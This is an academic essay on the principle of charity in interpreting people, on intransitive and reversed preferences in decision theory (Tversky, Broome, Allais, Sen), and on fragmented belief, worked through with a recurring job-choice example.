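### Five strengths of charity

Thagard and Nisbett (1983), in *Rationality and Charity*, distinguish five strengths of the principle:

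1. Do not assume in advance that people are irrational.
2. Do not give the view that they are irrational any head start.
3. Do not call people irrational without an empirically supported account of what they are doing when they break the norm.
4. Call people irrational only if the evidence is overwhelming.
5. Never call people irrational.

Each of the five strengths of the principle of charity can apply to translating what people say, describing how they reason, or explaining what they choose, which makes fifteen principles. Thagard and Nisbett accept the third strength in all three domains. They think the first two are too weak to be useful and the last two would stop researchers from discovering how people actually think.

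Their best example for translation is Hegel, who wrote that a moving thing is both here and not here at the same moment. Hegel used the German words for "and" and "not" in familiar ways, and he meant to challenge the principle that contradictions are never true. A translator who removed the contradiction would misinterpret him. The translator can accept it without having to find contradictions everywhere in Hegel, because nobody infers everything that follows from what they believe.

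Thagard and Nisbett cite experiments on reasoning in which people judged that an unusual proportion of boys is as likely at a hospital with 45 births a day as at one with 15. It is more likely at the smaller hospital, because small samples vary more. If boys and girls are equally likely, more than 60 per cent of the babies will be boys on about 15 per cent of days at the smaller hospital, but on only about 7 per cent of days at the larger. Thagard and Nisbett think we can call this judgment an error because we can describe how people are reasoning instead. Those without statistical training tend to fall back on more familiar ways of reasoning that ignore chance, and training improves their answers.

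Thagard and Nisbett concede that charity is most plausible for choices, since some unnoticed belief or desire might justify almost any choice. People who bet badly, for example, may be paying for amusement. But Thagard and Nisbett want independent evidence of such a desire before an interpreter ascribes it. They are also more tentative about calling choices irrational, partly because psychologists were still working out how people choose and partly because the norms of decision theory might need revision.

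They add that if we could never judge people irrational, we could not hope to teach them to reason better. This argument is weaker, because it gives us a reason to want errors to be identifiable but no evidence that a particular choice is an error. Their case for the third strength rests on the examples, which show only that some irrationality is intelligible.

### Davidson's argument

Davidson's case for charity concerns what beliefs and desires are, so if it is sound, it limits what any evidence could show. It has four premises:

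1. An attitude is the particular belief or desire it is partly because of its relations to the agent's other attitudes.
2. These relations are largely rational ones, such as one belief supporting another, or a belief and a desire together giving a reason to act.
3. An attitude can survive the loss of some of these relations, but not of most of them.
4. To find an agent inconsistent, an interpreter has to identify the attitudes that conflict.

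It follows that an interpreter can ascribe inconsistency only to an agent whose attitudes are largely consistent.

Someone who believes that it is about to rain and wants to stay dry will tend to take an umbrella. If she also believes that whenever it rains it pours, she will expect a downpour. She might forget the umbrella and still believe that rain is coming. But if she takes no precautions, expects no water, draws no conclusions about wet streets and isn't surprised when the sky stays clear, an interpreter no longer has any reason to say that she has a belief about rain.

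Davidson does not list the norms an agent must follow or say how often she must follow them. He does hold that nobody can believe an obvious contradiction while recognising it as one, though a person can believe something and also believe its negation if she does not put the two together. Hegel is an awkward case for this claim because he seems to profess such a belief. Davidson would say that anyone who ascribes it to him has misinterpreted him, while Thagard and Nisbett think that we understand him well enough to take him at his word. Even if they are right, the main argument still holds, because we can tell that Hegel meant it only because the rest of his philosophy is orderly enough for us to follow.

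Davidson also saw a tension in any explanation of irrationality. We make an action rational after all if we find a good enough reason for it, but if we ascribe too much confusion to the person, we lose the background of rationality we need to identify anything they do as confused.

### Objections to the premises

In *Radical interpretation and epistemology*, Colin McGinn argues that interpretation can begin without charity. His interpreter ascribes perceptual experiences first, and only then beliefs and meanings. We can see that Nora is looking at a hospital, and so ascribe to her an experience of a hospital, before we decide whether her beliefs about it are true. McGinn adds that if charity were built into interpretation, traditional doubts about whether there is an external world would never arise, a result he thinks absurd.

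Davidson would not have found that absurd, since he held that such general doubts make no sense. But McGinn's objection weakens the principle of correspondence, and Ludwig finds a further gap in Davidson's case for it. Davidson argued that language is public by nature, so speakers must be interpretable from public evidence. Ludwig replies that this guarantees only that people with similar beliefs and expressive powers could understand one another. Davidson needs the stronger claim that any possible speaker could interpret any other in any circumstances.

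Premise 1 is easier to defend. We cannot tell from Nora's experience of the hospital alone whether she believes that it is well run, or that it is about to close. To infer her beliefs, we have to assume that she forms them from experience in a roughly sensible way, which again means assuming coherence.

Daniel Dennett's work separately supports premise 2. To take what he calls the intentional stance towards something is to treat it as a rational agent and predict that it will do what its beliefs and desires give it reason to do. Ludwig points out that we could not hope to predict from physics where a colleague's body will be at noon tomorrow, but can do so easily if we know that she intends to meet us for lunch. Dennett concluded that such predictions are possible only if we assume rationality. Thagard and Nisbett reply that we can also discover which faulty rule someone uses and predict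 her errors from that. They are right about this, but their method still needs premise 2. To predict a bettor's mistake from a faulty rule for comparing bets, we have to assume that she wants to win and understands what the prizes are.

Christopher Cherniak objected that premise 3 requires too much rationality. He thought that an agent needs only minimal rationality and that no particular inferences are compulsory, since we can supposedly imagine people who find our hardest inferences easy and our easiest ones hard. Ludwig replies that these people would need our concepts to make the difficult inferences, and that we would not credit anyone with a concept who could not make the simplest inferences involving it. Someone who never saw that "it is cold and wet" implies "it is cold" would not have the concept of "and". The reply seems right for inferences as basic as this one. But people can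 clearly have the concept of preference without noticing that their own preferences are circular, so the reply does little to show that an agent's preferences must be transitive.

Stephen Stich thought experiments on reasoning show people to be irrational in ways we can describe perfectly well. Thagard and Nisbett quote him as saying that only errors we cannot imagine making ourselves are an obstacle to ascribing beliefs. In one well-known task, subjects see four cards showing E, C, 5 and 4, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. They have to find out whether every card with a vowel has an odd number on its other side. They should turn over E and 4, but many students turn over E and 5.

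Ludwig replies, much as in premise 4, that we can recognise the mistake only because we assume that the students understood the instructions, wanted to follow them and knew which cards they were touching. He also suggests that some took the rule to work in both directions, so that an odd number would require a vowel, which would explain why they turned over the 5. Stich's examples therefore do not refute Davidson's conclusion, but they suggest that the limit allows a great deal of inconsistency. Stich's own test, whether we can imagine making the error, is close to Grandy's principle of humanity.

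### Circular choices between gambles

How much inconsistency charity has to accommodate depends on how people actually choose. Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, designed a set of gambles to produce circular choices:

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Expected winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
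| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

The cards gave the prize as a number but showed the chance of winning only as the black part of a disc. Tversky expected some people to ignore the small difference in chances between neighbouring gambles and pick the larger prize, choosing a over b, b over c, and so on. He expected the same people to notice the large difference in chances between a and e, and to choose e.

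Tversky tested 18 Harvard undergraduates and kept the eight whose early choices tended to follow this pattern. Over five weekly sessions, each of them made every comparison 20 times. One student chose a over b 15 times, b over c 17 times, c over d 16 times and d over e 17 times, but chose e over a 17 times. Six of the eight students had intransitive majority choices, and Tversky calculated that chance was unlikely to explain this for five of them. Most of his subjects said afterwards that people's preferences should be transitive, and some found it hard to believe that their own had not been.

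Tversky doubted that these students were irrational. Comparing options one feature at a time saves effort and usually works well, and he had designed the gambles to exploit it. He thought the same thing happens outside the laboratory. A buyer who plans to buy a basic car for $2,089 adds power steering, a radio and power brakes because each seems worth its small extra cost. The total comes to $2,593, and she may then prefer the basic car to the one with all three additions.

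Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, in *Transitivity of Preferences*, object that majority choices can form a circle even if the person has a consistent ranking on every occasion. They imagine a professor who always chooses the meeting place nearest to where she is teaching. Her ranking of three places is ABC on Mondays, BCA on Wednesdays and CAB on Fridays. She therefore chooses A over B two thirds of the time, and does the same for B over C and C over A.

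They therefore use a different test. Write P(x, y) for the probability that someone chooses x over y. If she has a transitive ranking on every occasion, then whenever she ranks x above y and y above z, she also ranks x above z. The first two rankings must occur together with a probability of at least P(x, y) + P(y, z) − 1, so

P(x, z) ≥ P(x, y) + P(y, z) − 1.

The professor passes, since 2/3 + 2/3 − 1 is exactly 1/3, the rate at which she chooses A over C. Nora fails because she chose the hospital over the bank only 40 per cent of the time. She chose the hospital over the school 90 per cent of the time and the school over the bank 70 per cent, so the rate should have been at least 60 per cent. But ten choices per pair are too few to conclude much, because underlying rates of 86, 62 and 48 per cent would pass the test and could easily have produced her choices.

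When Regenwetter and colleagues applied this test to Tversky's eight students, six failed it numerically, but only one failed by more than chance could readily explain, and that was not the student whose choices are described above. They then repeated the experiment with 18 students they had not screened, updating the prizes and adding two sets of gambles. Only one student failed significantly, on two of the three sets.

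The test favors transitivity because it lets a person's ranking change in any way from one choice to the next. Someone with stable circular preferences who often chose carelessly could also pass it. Regenwetter and colleagues concede that varying circular preferences might fit the same data. *Violations of transitive preference* (Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues, 2024) describes later analyses that compare how well different models explain each person's choices. These found strong evidence against shifting transitive rankings in three of Tversky's eight students and in about a quarter of the participants in four later versions of the experiment. Some people probably have circular preferences between these gambles, though most do not.

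An interpreter at the fifth strength of charity would have to say that even this minority of students had a consistent ranking each time, or misunderstood something. At the third strength, she could call their preferences circular if she had evidence for an account of how they chose. Tversky's shortcut is one candidate, but Birnbaum (2010) found that few people's choices between gambles fit any version of it, and Ranyard and colleagues found that some people are better described as weighing every difference in prize and chance. Neither reading gives these students a single value ordering, since circular preferences don't order the gambles at all and shifting rankings order them in several ways.

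### Choosing one gamble and pricing the other higher

In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported that people's choices between gambles can be inconsistent with the prices they put on them. In one pair, the safer gamble gave a 99 per cent chance of winning $4 and a 1 per cent chance of losing $1, and the riskier one gave a 33 per cent chance of winning $16 and a 67 per cent chance of losing $2. Their average payoffs are almost the same, $3.95 and $3.94. People first chose between such gambles and later priced each one. In the first experiment, 127 of 173 people put the higher price on the riskier gamble every time they had chosen the safer one.

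The economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to eliminate this effect. In their 1979 experiment, people who chose the safer gamble put a higher price on the riskier one 56 per cent of the time when nothing depended on their answers, and 70 per cent of the time when they could win or lose real money. Collins and James (2015) report that the effect survived all of Grether and Plott's changes to the method.

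Suppose Nora chooses the safer gamble but would sell it for $3.80, and would not sell the riskier one for less than $5. If each price is the sum she finds exactly as good as the gamble, then

riskier gamble ∼ $5 ≻ $3.80 ∼ safer gamble,

and by transitivity she prefers the riskier gamble, which she turned down. Braga (2003), in *Preference Reversal*, notes that there are two ways to read such a result. Her preferences may be intransitive, or her ranking may depend on whether someone asks her to choose or to name a price.

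A very charitable interpreter might suggest that Nora asks for more than the riskier gamble is worth to her, as sellers often do. Experimenters commonly use a procedure that removes the incentive to overprice. The seller names her lowest price, and the experimenter then draws an offer at random. If the offer is at least her price, she sells at that offer. Otherwise she keeps the gamble. Asking too much can't raise the amount she receives, and it may lose her a sale she would have liked.

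Lichtenstein and Slovic had a more plausible explanation. When people have to name a sum of money, they start from the size of the prize and do not adjust enough for the chance of winning it. Thagard and Nisbett require this sort of account, and the mistake is easy to imagine making. In *The preference reversal phenomenon*, Cox and Grether found reversals in the first round of an auction. According to Collins and James, Cox and Grether also made reversals less common, which suggests that some are mistakes people can learn to avoid. But the explanation applies only to prices, and people may make other mistakes when they choose. Accepting it gives an interpreter a reason to distrust Nora's prices, but that is not enough to conclude that her choice shows what she values.

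### Three rankings for one circle

Davidson discusses a circle much like Nora's. A tenant can rent a large house for $1,000 a month, a medium one for $800 or a small one for $600. He prefers the large house to the medium one and the medium one to the small one, because each step up adds only a modest cost. But he prefers the small house to the large one, because the difference in rent is too great. When Davidson objects that the tenant could never choose among all three, the tenant says that he would take the large house. He prefers the small house to the large one only when the medium one is unavailable.

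Davidson decides that he should never have tried to get the tenant to accept the principles of decision theory. In his view, anyone who has beliefs and desires already follows these principles for the most part, so a person who breaks them is departing from his own standards. The four premises don't support a claim this strong. They require the tenant to be largely consistent, but a tenant who was consistent about everything except these houses would meet that requirement whether or not he cared about transitivity.

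Nora understands what the three jobs are, knows that she can take only one, and has ordinary reasons for liking each of them. That is enough background for an interpreter to ascribe three circular preferences to her, and Davidson's argument does not require the interpreter to remove the circle. A stronger principle of charity would not help the interpreter choose among the three orderings that reverse only one of her usual choices, because even an interpreter who refused ever to call Nora inconsistent could adopt any of them.

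## Removing inconsistency by describing the options more finely

Nora's preferences form a circle only if the bank job she takes over the hospital is the same option as the bank job she turns down for the school. Suppose we count these as two options, according to which job she refuses. Her usual choices then give

bank (hospital refused) ≻ hospital ≻ school ≻ bank (school refused).

This ranking contains no circle, and the utilities 4, 3, 2 and 1 represent it. Philosophers call this move redescription. It splits one option into several by adding detail, so preferences that seemed to conflict are no longer about the same options.

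Splitting the hospital job or the school job works just as well. Whichever job we split, one version is at the top of the ranking and the other is at the bottom, so we cannot tell from the ranking how good she thinks that job is. We also cannot tell which job she would take if her friend offered all three at once. Taking the bank job would then mean refusing both of the others, which is a new option, and none of her thirty choices shows where it ranks.

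### Changes of mind

An interpreter can also remove a circle by assigning each preference to a time. Piper (2008), in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, describes Cyril, who picks F over G, then G over H, then H over F. If his preferences stayed the same throughout, they are circular. But he may have changed his mind before the last choice, and now prefer H to G and G to F. Piper argues that because this explanation is always available, no series of choices could show that someone's preferences were intransitive.

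In 1955, Davidson, J. C. C. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes treated preferences as dispositions and choices as evidence of them. On this view, Cyril's choices count against his rationality unless we learn that he changed his mind. Piper answers that someone who changes his mind after every choice has a series of momentary rankings, each consistent. That is true, but it does not show that Cyril changes his mind after every choice. We could test this by asking him to make the same three choices again. As with Nora, if the pattern kept recurring, it would be hard to explain by changes of mind.

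Treating every circular ranking as a change of mind also has a drawback. Piper's character Amos ranks honesty, being entertaining and tact in a circle. If he has merely changed his mind, he gives up honesty very easily. Clyde, a more extreme case, reorders all his priorities at every choice, so nobody could catch him in an inconsistency. He remembers his earlier rankings, but he has no lasting goal that would make them matter to him. He cannot even settle a tie by tossing a coin, because once the coin has landed he has no more reason to choose the winning option than he had before.

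Piper concludes that a genuine preference must hold across time. This is too strict if it applies to every change of taste, since someone who stops liking a brand of mustard did prefer it before. But Clyde does seem to lack values, even though his preferences are consistent at every moment.

### Broome's argument against moderate Humeanism

The philosopher John Broome based an argument about rationality on how easily options can be redescribed. *Can a Humean be moderate?* (Broome 1993) defines a Humean as someone who thinks that no single preference can be irrational, not even preferring the destruction of the world to a scratched finger. A moderate Humean, unlike an extreme one, also thinks that some combinations of preferences are irrational, such as circular ones. *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes* (Filipović 2024) describes standard decision theory as a formal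 version of the moderate view.

Broome's example is a traveller called Maurice. He prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, because cities bore him, and prefers Rome to mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because staying at home would then be cowardly. The argument, which Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, reconstructs in seven steps, goes roughly as follows:

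1. Rational preferences are transitive.
2. Maurice's preferences among home, Rome and mountaineering are circular, yet they seem rational.
3. We can reconcile these claims by splitting home into two options. He ranks home (Rome refused) first, then Rome, then mountaineering, then home (mountaineering refused).
4. If any difference at all can split an option, we can remove every circle in the same way, and transitivity forbids nothing.
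5. To avoid this, we must either deny that certain differences make two options distinct, or require people to be indifferent between certain options that do differ.
6. Either limit implies that some single preference is irrational, which a Humean cannot accept.
7. A moderate Humean must therefore become an extreme one or stop being a Humean.

Filipović illustrates step 4 with Herb, an investor whose only aim is a high return. Herb prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat, because of how he feels about each pairing. His preferences look plainly irrational, but if Fiat offered alongside Renault counts as a different option from Fiat offered alongside Volkswagen, he has a transitive ranking, as Maurice does.

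Nora's case shows why the two limits in step 5 have the same effect. Suppose the bank job is equally good whichever other job she refused. If we therefore treat the two bank jobs as one option, her preferences are circular again. If we keep them separate but require her to be indifferent between them, she violates that requirement, because she ranks the hospital and the school between them. Under either limit, we have to say that it would be irrational to prefer one bank job to the other.

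Broome uses the word "justifier" for a difference that makes a preference rational. Cowardice can be one, because it can make staying at home worse. Filipović objects that it is often unclear what else qualifies. Suppose Maurice would spend his time at home watching a documentary about mountains, and would feel silly doing so after refusing to climb one. If feeling silly is a justifier, it is hard to see why Herb's feelings about car makers are not. If it isn't, Maurice may wonder why he should ignore something he cares about. This is a difficulty for anyone applying Broome's rule, but it does not refute the argument, which depends only on the claim that some limit is necessary.

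### Replies to Broome

James Dreier replied in 1996 that transitivity still restricts Maurice's preferences after the split. If Maurice prefers home (Rome refused) to Rome, and Rome to mountaineering, he must also prefer home (Rome refused) to mountaineering. He can never face that choice, because that version of home is available only when the alternative is Rome. But he can imagine it by asking whether he would rather stay at home than go mountaineering if staying were not cowardly. If he would not, his preferences are intransitive. Dreier would also call him irrational if he did not care which alternative he was refusing.

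Mamou objects with the case of Mauricette, who has the same circular preferences as Maurice. For her, the special choice is between Rome and home, because visiting Rome when she could have stayed at home makes her homesick. She has no reason to prefer home (Rome refused) to mountaineering, so she fails the test that Maurice passes, although her preferences seem just as reasonable. Dreier could answer by splitting Rome instead of home, since her homesickness depends on what she gave up to visit Rome. Mamou considers a broader amendment, under which agents check all such imaginary comparisons, and finds it too demanding, but an interpreter who already knows Mauricette's reason would not need to check them all.

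Filipović objects instead that Herb could have all the imaginary preferences Dreier requires. This shows that the test is lenient, but someone who admits that she doesn't care which job she refused will still fail it. However, much of Broome's conclusion still holds despite Dreier's reply, because any pattern of preferences between options that people can actually choose is rational for someone with suitable imaginary preferences.

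Philip Pettit argued in 1991 that people want options because of the properties those options have. He also argued that decision theory cannot determine which options are the same, so we need our ordinary understanding of what moves people. On his approach, two options are distinct if they differ in a property that the agent wants or wants to avoid. Baccelli and Mongin (2021), in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, doubt that this differs much from Dreier's approach, since those properties are the agent's reasons for her preferences.

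Mamou rejects step 6. Decision theory starts from a description of the options that is supposed to include everything the agent cares about. Maurice's preferences are irrational if the description lists three options and rational if it lists four, and the two descriptions cannot both be complete. Mamou reads moderate Humeanism as applying only after a description has been chosen, so a Humean can leave that choice to a separate theory.

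The same reasoning applies to wording. In a well-known experiment about a disease expected to kill 600 people, most subjects prefer saving 200 for certain to a one-third chance of saving everyone. But when the options are described in terms of deaths, they prefer a one-third chance that nobody dies to the certainty that 400 die. Mamou points out that we can call them inconsistent only if we assume that being saved and not dying are the same outcome to them.

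Filipović replies that Herb could honestly list four options too, since the pairing matters to him. Mamou's separate theory would therefore need rules, and a rule that excluded Herb's list would have to imply that he should not care about the pairing. Broome said a Humean could not make that kind of judgement. Mamou concedes that Humeanism might still fail at this earlier stage, so Broome's problem now arises there and remains unsolved.

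Filipović would stop splitting options altogether. One reason is that redescription does not protect Maurice from a money pump. If he started with a mountaineering trip, he would pay to swap it for Rome, and pay again to swap Rome for staying at home. If the dealer then offered him mountaineering, he would pay a third time to avoid being a coward. Broome thought this was as unfair as stealing Maurice's shirt and selling it back to him, because the new offer changes what staying at home amounts to. Filipović answers that the dealer knows nothing that Maurice doesn't. If money pumps are why preferences should be transitive, they support transitivity only among things people can trade.

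Filipović therefore describes Maurice's options simply as home, Rome and mountaineering, accepts that his preferences are circular, and denies that rationality requires transitivity in every situation. Maurice could avoid cycling through the options by taking the first acceptable offer. Filipović leaves open which situations call for which rule, deferring that question to later work. Maurice may be rational on this view, but it gives an interpreter no ranking of his three options.

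The five views set different conditions for splitting an option:

| View | Two descriptions pick out different options when | Nora's two bank jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Broome | the difference makes it rational to prefer one | Different only if refusing the hospital rather than the school makes the bank job better or worse |
| Dreier | the agent really does prefer one, if only in imagination | Different if she cares which job she refused |
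| Pettit | they differ in a property the agent wants or wants to avoid | Different if, say, refusing hospital work would make her feel guilty |
| Mamou | the agent's complete description separates them | Different if her own account of the choice lists both |
| Filipović | the agent could choose either whatever else was on offer | The same job, so her preferences are circular |

### The last apple

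The economist Amartya Sen argues in *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993) that we cannot judge whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the person's objectives, values or norms. In one of his examples, a dinner guest sees a single apple left in the fruit basket and politely takes nothing. If there had been two apples, she would have taken one.

If x is taking nothing, y is taking the first apple and z is taking the second, she chooses x from {x, y} but y from {x, y, z}. This violates a condition more basic than transitivity, which is that someone who chooses an option from a list should still choose it when other options are removed. No fixed preferences among x, y and z, even circular ones, would make her choice the best option both times.

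Redescription treats taking the last apple and taking one of two as different options. The list with one apple is then no longer a shorter version of the list with two, so the condition does not apply. On Broome's view, this distinction is legitimate if rudeness makes taking the apple worse. Dreier objects that someone may not have the preference that would make sense of her choices. A guest who never thought about manners might have chosen inconsistently, even though a politer guest could have made the same choices for a good reason. This objection seems decisive for an interpreter, who is trying to find this guest's values.

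Bossert and Suzumura (2008), in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, keep the original description of the apple and add a norm, represented as a list of forbidden choices. Here the norm forbids choosing y from {x, y}. The guest chooses the best permitted option, so one ordering with y at the top explains both choices.

The two treatments attribute different values to her. According to the redescription, she would rather go without than take the last apple. On Bossert and Suzumura's account, she prefers the apple to nothing even when it is the last one, but the norm stops her from taking it. To decide between them, we would have to find out whether she cares about leaving the apple for someone else or is just following a rule.

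Sen has another example, in which the chooser learns something from the longer list. Someone accepts an acquaintance's invitation to tea, but would stay at home if the acquaintance offered cocaine as well. Suppose tea in a drug-free house is worth 10 to him, staying at home 6, and tea in a house where people take cocaine 2. If he is 90 per cent sure that the house is drug-free, tea has an expected utility of 9.2. The offer of cocaine lowers that to 2. Only his beliefs have changed, so we can treat the two kinds of tea as different options without claiming that it is rational to care about the list itself.

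### The Allais choices

Redescription is harder to defend in the puzzle due to Allais. In the version Baccelli and Mongin discuss, someone draws one of 100 numbered balls, and the prizes are in millions of francs:

| Lottery | Balls 1–10 | Ball 11 | Balls 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| B | 500 | 0 | 100 |
| C | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| D | 500 | 0 | 0 |

Allais favoured A over B and D over C. Mongin (2019), in *The Allais paradox*, emphasises that Allais was describing how a rational person would choose, so saying that people make mistakes does not answer him. Allais's preferences violate the sure-thing principle, which says that if two lotteries pay the same on some of the balls, changing that shared payment should not affect which lottery is better. A and B both pay 100 on balls 12 to 100, and lowering that payment to 0 turns A into C and B into D.

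The usual redescription adds regret. Someone who chooses B and draws ball 11 has given up a certain 100 million for nothing. Someone who chooses D and draws ball 11 would probably have won nothing anyway, and so has less to regret. We therefore replace B's 0 with "0 with regret". Let u(0) = 0, u(100) = 1 and u(500) = 1.2. Then D is worth 0.10 × 1.2 = 0.12, more than C's 0.11. A is worth 1, and B is worth

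0.10 × 1.2 + 0.89 × 1 + 0.01 × u(0 with regret) = 1.01 + 0.01 × u(0 with regret).

A is better than B as long as u(0 with regret) is below −1. With these numbers, regret has to lower utility by more than winning 100 million francs would raise it. If u(0 with regret) is −2, B is worth 0.99.

The decision theorist Howard Raiffa complained in 1968 that when outcomes are redescribed in this way, "no longer is zero the same as zero". Dreier suggests asking the chooser whether the two zeros differ for her. Baccelli and Mongin doubt that this would help. She might say that she would have regretted choosing B, but her answer would not tell us which outcomes to split or by how much they differ.

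They also object that the redescription is incomplete, because someone who chooses A and draws one of the first ten balls will regret missing 500 million. Suppose she compares the two lotteries ball by ball and minimizes her greatest possible regret. With the utilities above, that regret is 1.2 − 1 = 0.2 if she chooses A and 1 if she chooses B. It is likewise 0.2 for C and 1 for D, since those lotteries also pay the same as each other on balls 12 to 100. She therefore chooses A and C, which is not what Allais recommended. Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden's theory of regret can produce his choices, but only by assuming a separate draw for each lottery.

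Disappointment works better. It depends on how far a prize falls short of the lottery's average payout, which is 139 million for B and 50 million for D. If a shortfall of 50 million or less does not bother her, but one of 139 million lowers her utility by 2, the expected utilities are again 0.99 for B and 0.12 for D. (Baccelli and Mongin compare worst outcomes instead, which on their formula would favour C over D.) But the value to her of drawing ball 11 now depends on what the other balls would have paid, so her preferences between sums of money still violate the sure-thing principle. After the redescription, her preferences satisfy the principle only because it no longer applies to them. Baccelli and Mongin conclude that we must decide whether to defend the principle or Allais's preferences.

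That may be too pessimistic about what redescription can achieve. Wolfgang Schwarz would keep the rule of maximising expected utility and limit the utility function instead. For example, if a person's disappointment depended only on the size of the shortfall, her choices between some lotteries would restrict what she could consistently choose elsewhere. An interpreter could then test whether she minds disappointment that much. But according to Schwarz, Mongin and Baccelli (2020), in *Expected Utility Theory, Jeffrey's Decision Theory, and the Paradoxes*, think it would be quite impractical to model regret this way.

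### Night work at the hospital

All five views allow us to split Nora's hospital job by whether it involves night work. Given what she expects in each comparison, her choices fit the ranking

hospital without nights ≻ school ≻ bank ≻ hospital with nights.

Nora's case differs from Maurice's because he really does refuse mountaineering on one occasion and Rome on the other. She has a single hospital offer, and whether it involves nights does not depend on which other job she is considering. The split therefore describes what she expects, and at least one of her expectations is wrong.

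The ranking could still be a correct account of what she values. If the hospital job involves nights, the ranking orders her three actual offers as school, bank, hospital. If it doesn't, the order is hospital, school, bank.

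## When the conflict lies in the beliefs

Once we split Nora's hospital job by whether it involves nights, we can put numbers on what she values. Suppose the hospital is worth 10 to her without night work and 4 with it, the school 8 and the bank 6. If she thinks night work has probability p, the hospital's expected utility is

10(1 − p) + 4p = 10 − 6p.

She prefers the hospital to the school if this is more than 8, which means that p is below 1/3. She prefers the bank to the hospital if it is less than 6, which means that p is above 2/3. No single p gives both preferences:

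| Probability of night work | Hospital's expected utility | Order of the three offers |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1/3 | Above 8 | Hospital, school, bank |
| Between 1/3 and 2/3 | Between 6 and 8 | School, hospital, bank |
| Above 2/3 | Below 6 | School, bank, hospital |

Two inconsistent beliefs can produce the circle, however. Suppose she assumes a 0.1 probability of night work when she compares the hospital with the school, but 0.9 when she compares it with the bank. The hospital is then worth 9.4 in the first comparison, so she prefers it to the school, and 4.6 in the second, so she prefers the bank. She prefers the school to the bank whatever she believes about nights, so her choices form a circle even though her values never change.

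If the bank's recruiter had changed her mind about nights, as we considered earlier, something would have had to change it back whenever her friend returned to an earlier comparison. The present explanation is that she has both beliefs all along and uses one at a time. Philosophers call this fragmentation. A fragment is a part of someone's attitudes that is internally consistent and guides what she does only in some situations.

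### Nassau Street and the railway

The standard example comes from *Logic for Equivocators*, where Lewis recalls that he used to think that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east–west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. By "roughly" he meant within 20 degrees. But a street within 20 degrees of east–west and a railway within 20 degrees of north–south must be at least 50 degrees apart, so his three beliefs could not all be true, although any two could.

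Lewis thought that his beliefs had broken into two overlapping fragments. One included his belief about the street's direction, the other included his belief about the railway's direction, and both included his belief that the two were parallel. He used different fragments in different situations, so he never reasoned from all three beliefs at once. He counted a claim as true according to his beliefs if it was true according to at least one fragment. He therefore believed each of the three claims but not their conjunction, which was true according to neither fragment. When he put the fragments together, he kept the belief that the street and the railway were parallel, gave up the other two, and concluded that both ran northeast–southwest.

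Egan (2021), in *Fragmented Models of Belief*, imagines how someone with these beliefs would behave. When asked which way is north, he points across the street if he is on Nassau Street and along the tracks if he is on the train. To get from the street to the railway, he always sets off at right angles to the street. Egan argues that describing him as having a single, inconsistent set of beliefs would not help us explain what he does. It is hard to say how someone who thought Princeton was geometrically impossible would act, and this man finds his way about quite confidently. He acts as though he had one sensible map for the street and another for the train.

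### How a mind comes to be divided

Robert Stalnaker used the same idea to explain why people fail to believe everything that follows from what they believe. He represented a belief state as the set of possible worlds that a person has not ruled out. If P and "if P, then Q" are both true in all of these worlds, so is Q. A person with only one belief state therefore could not believe the first two without believing Q. Stalnaker solved this by allowing a person to have several belief states at once. *Fragmentation and information access* (Elga and Rayo 2019) quotes his definition, on which someone believes P when at least one of her belief states entails it. She can then believe P in one state and "if P, then Q" in another without believing Q.

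Egan gives the example of a friend who was watching a film at home when a storm cut off the power. The friend decided to go upstairs and check email on the computer instead, flipped the switch, and felt foolish when nothing happened. The friend clearly knew that computers need electricity, but did not use that knowledge when deciding what to do.

People can also act on different beliefs at the same time. Egan adapts a case of Stalnaker's about a man who plays expert chess while giving his classmates sincere but terrible advice on their own games. We need one set of beliefs to explain his moves and another to explain his advice, so we have to say which of his activities each fragment guides, as well as when and where it does so.

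The obvious reason for having a divided mind is that attention and memory are limited. A driver in Baltimore doesn't need to think about the streets of New Brunswick. But Egan (2008), in *Seeing and believing*, argues that division could be useful even to someone with unlimited processing power. Some of the ways we form beliefs, perhaps including perception, are unreliable. If we keep the resulting beliefs apart from the rest, we draw fewer false conclusions from them and let them guide less of what we do. Suppose Nora automatically believes whatever a recruiter tells her, and the bank's recruiter wrongly tells her that the hospital job involves night shifts. Asking the hospital would be best, but if she doesn't, she is better off using that belief only when she is thinking about the bank.

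A person with divided beliefs must also update them unevenly in response to evidence. As Egan points out, if a person added each new piece of information to every fragment, the fragments would grow more alike, and it would be hard to see how they had come to differ. Nora might have read in the hospital's brochure that new staff work days and used that only when comparing the hospital with the school, while using the recruiter's remark only in comparisons with the bank.

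### Information for one task and not another

Elga and Rayo describe such a person with what they call an access table, which lists the information available to her in each kind of situation. Their simplest case is Jack, who has a neighbour called Beatrice Ogden in apartment 23-H. If someone asks Jack how he knows Beatrice Ogden, he answers at once that she lives in 23-H, but if someone asks him who lives in 23-H, he can't remember. The same fact answers both questions, so we cannot predict his answers just by listing what he believes.

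In another of their cases, a witness to a crime confidently picks men with thin, bearded faces out of line-ups, but confidently helps a police artist draw a fat, beardless face. If we called her uncertain, we would wrongly expect her to hesitate. If we said she believes both that the man had a beard and that he did not, we could not distinguish her from a second witness who picks out beardless men and describes a bearded one. An access table distinguishes them because it gives one description of the criminal for line-ups and another for sketches.

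On this model, a person acts rationally in a situation if she maximises expected utility using the probabilities in the row of her table for that situation. Elga and Rayo keep her desires the same in every situation. *Fragmentation and logical omniscience* (2021) develops the model into a decision theory for people who don't see everything that follows from what they know. In Nora's table, the probability of night work would be 0.1 for comparisons with the school and 0.9 for comparisons with the bank.

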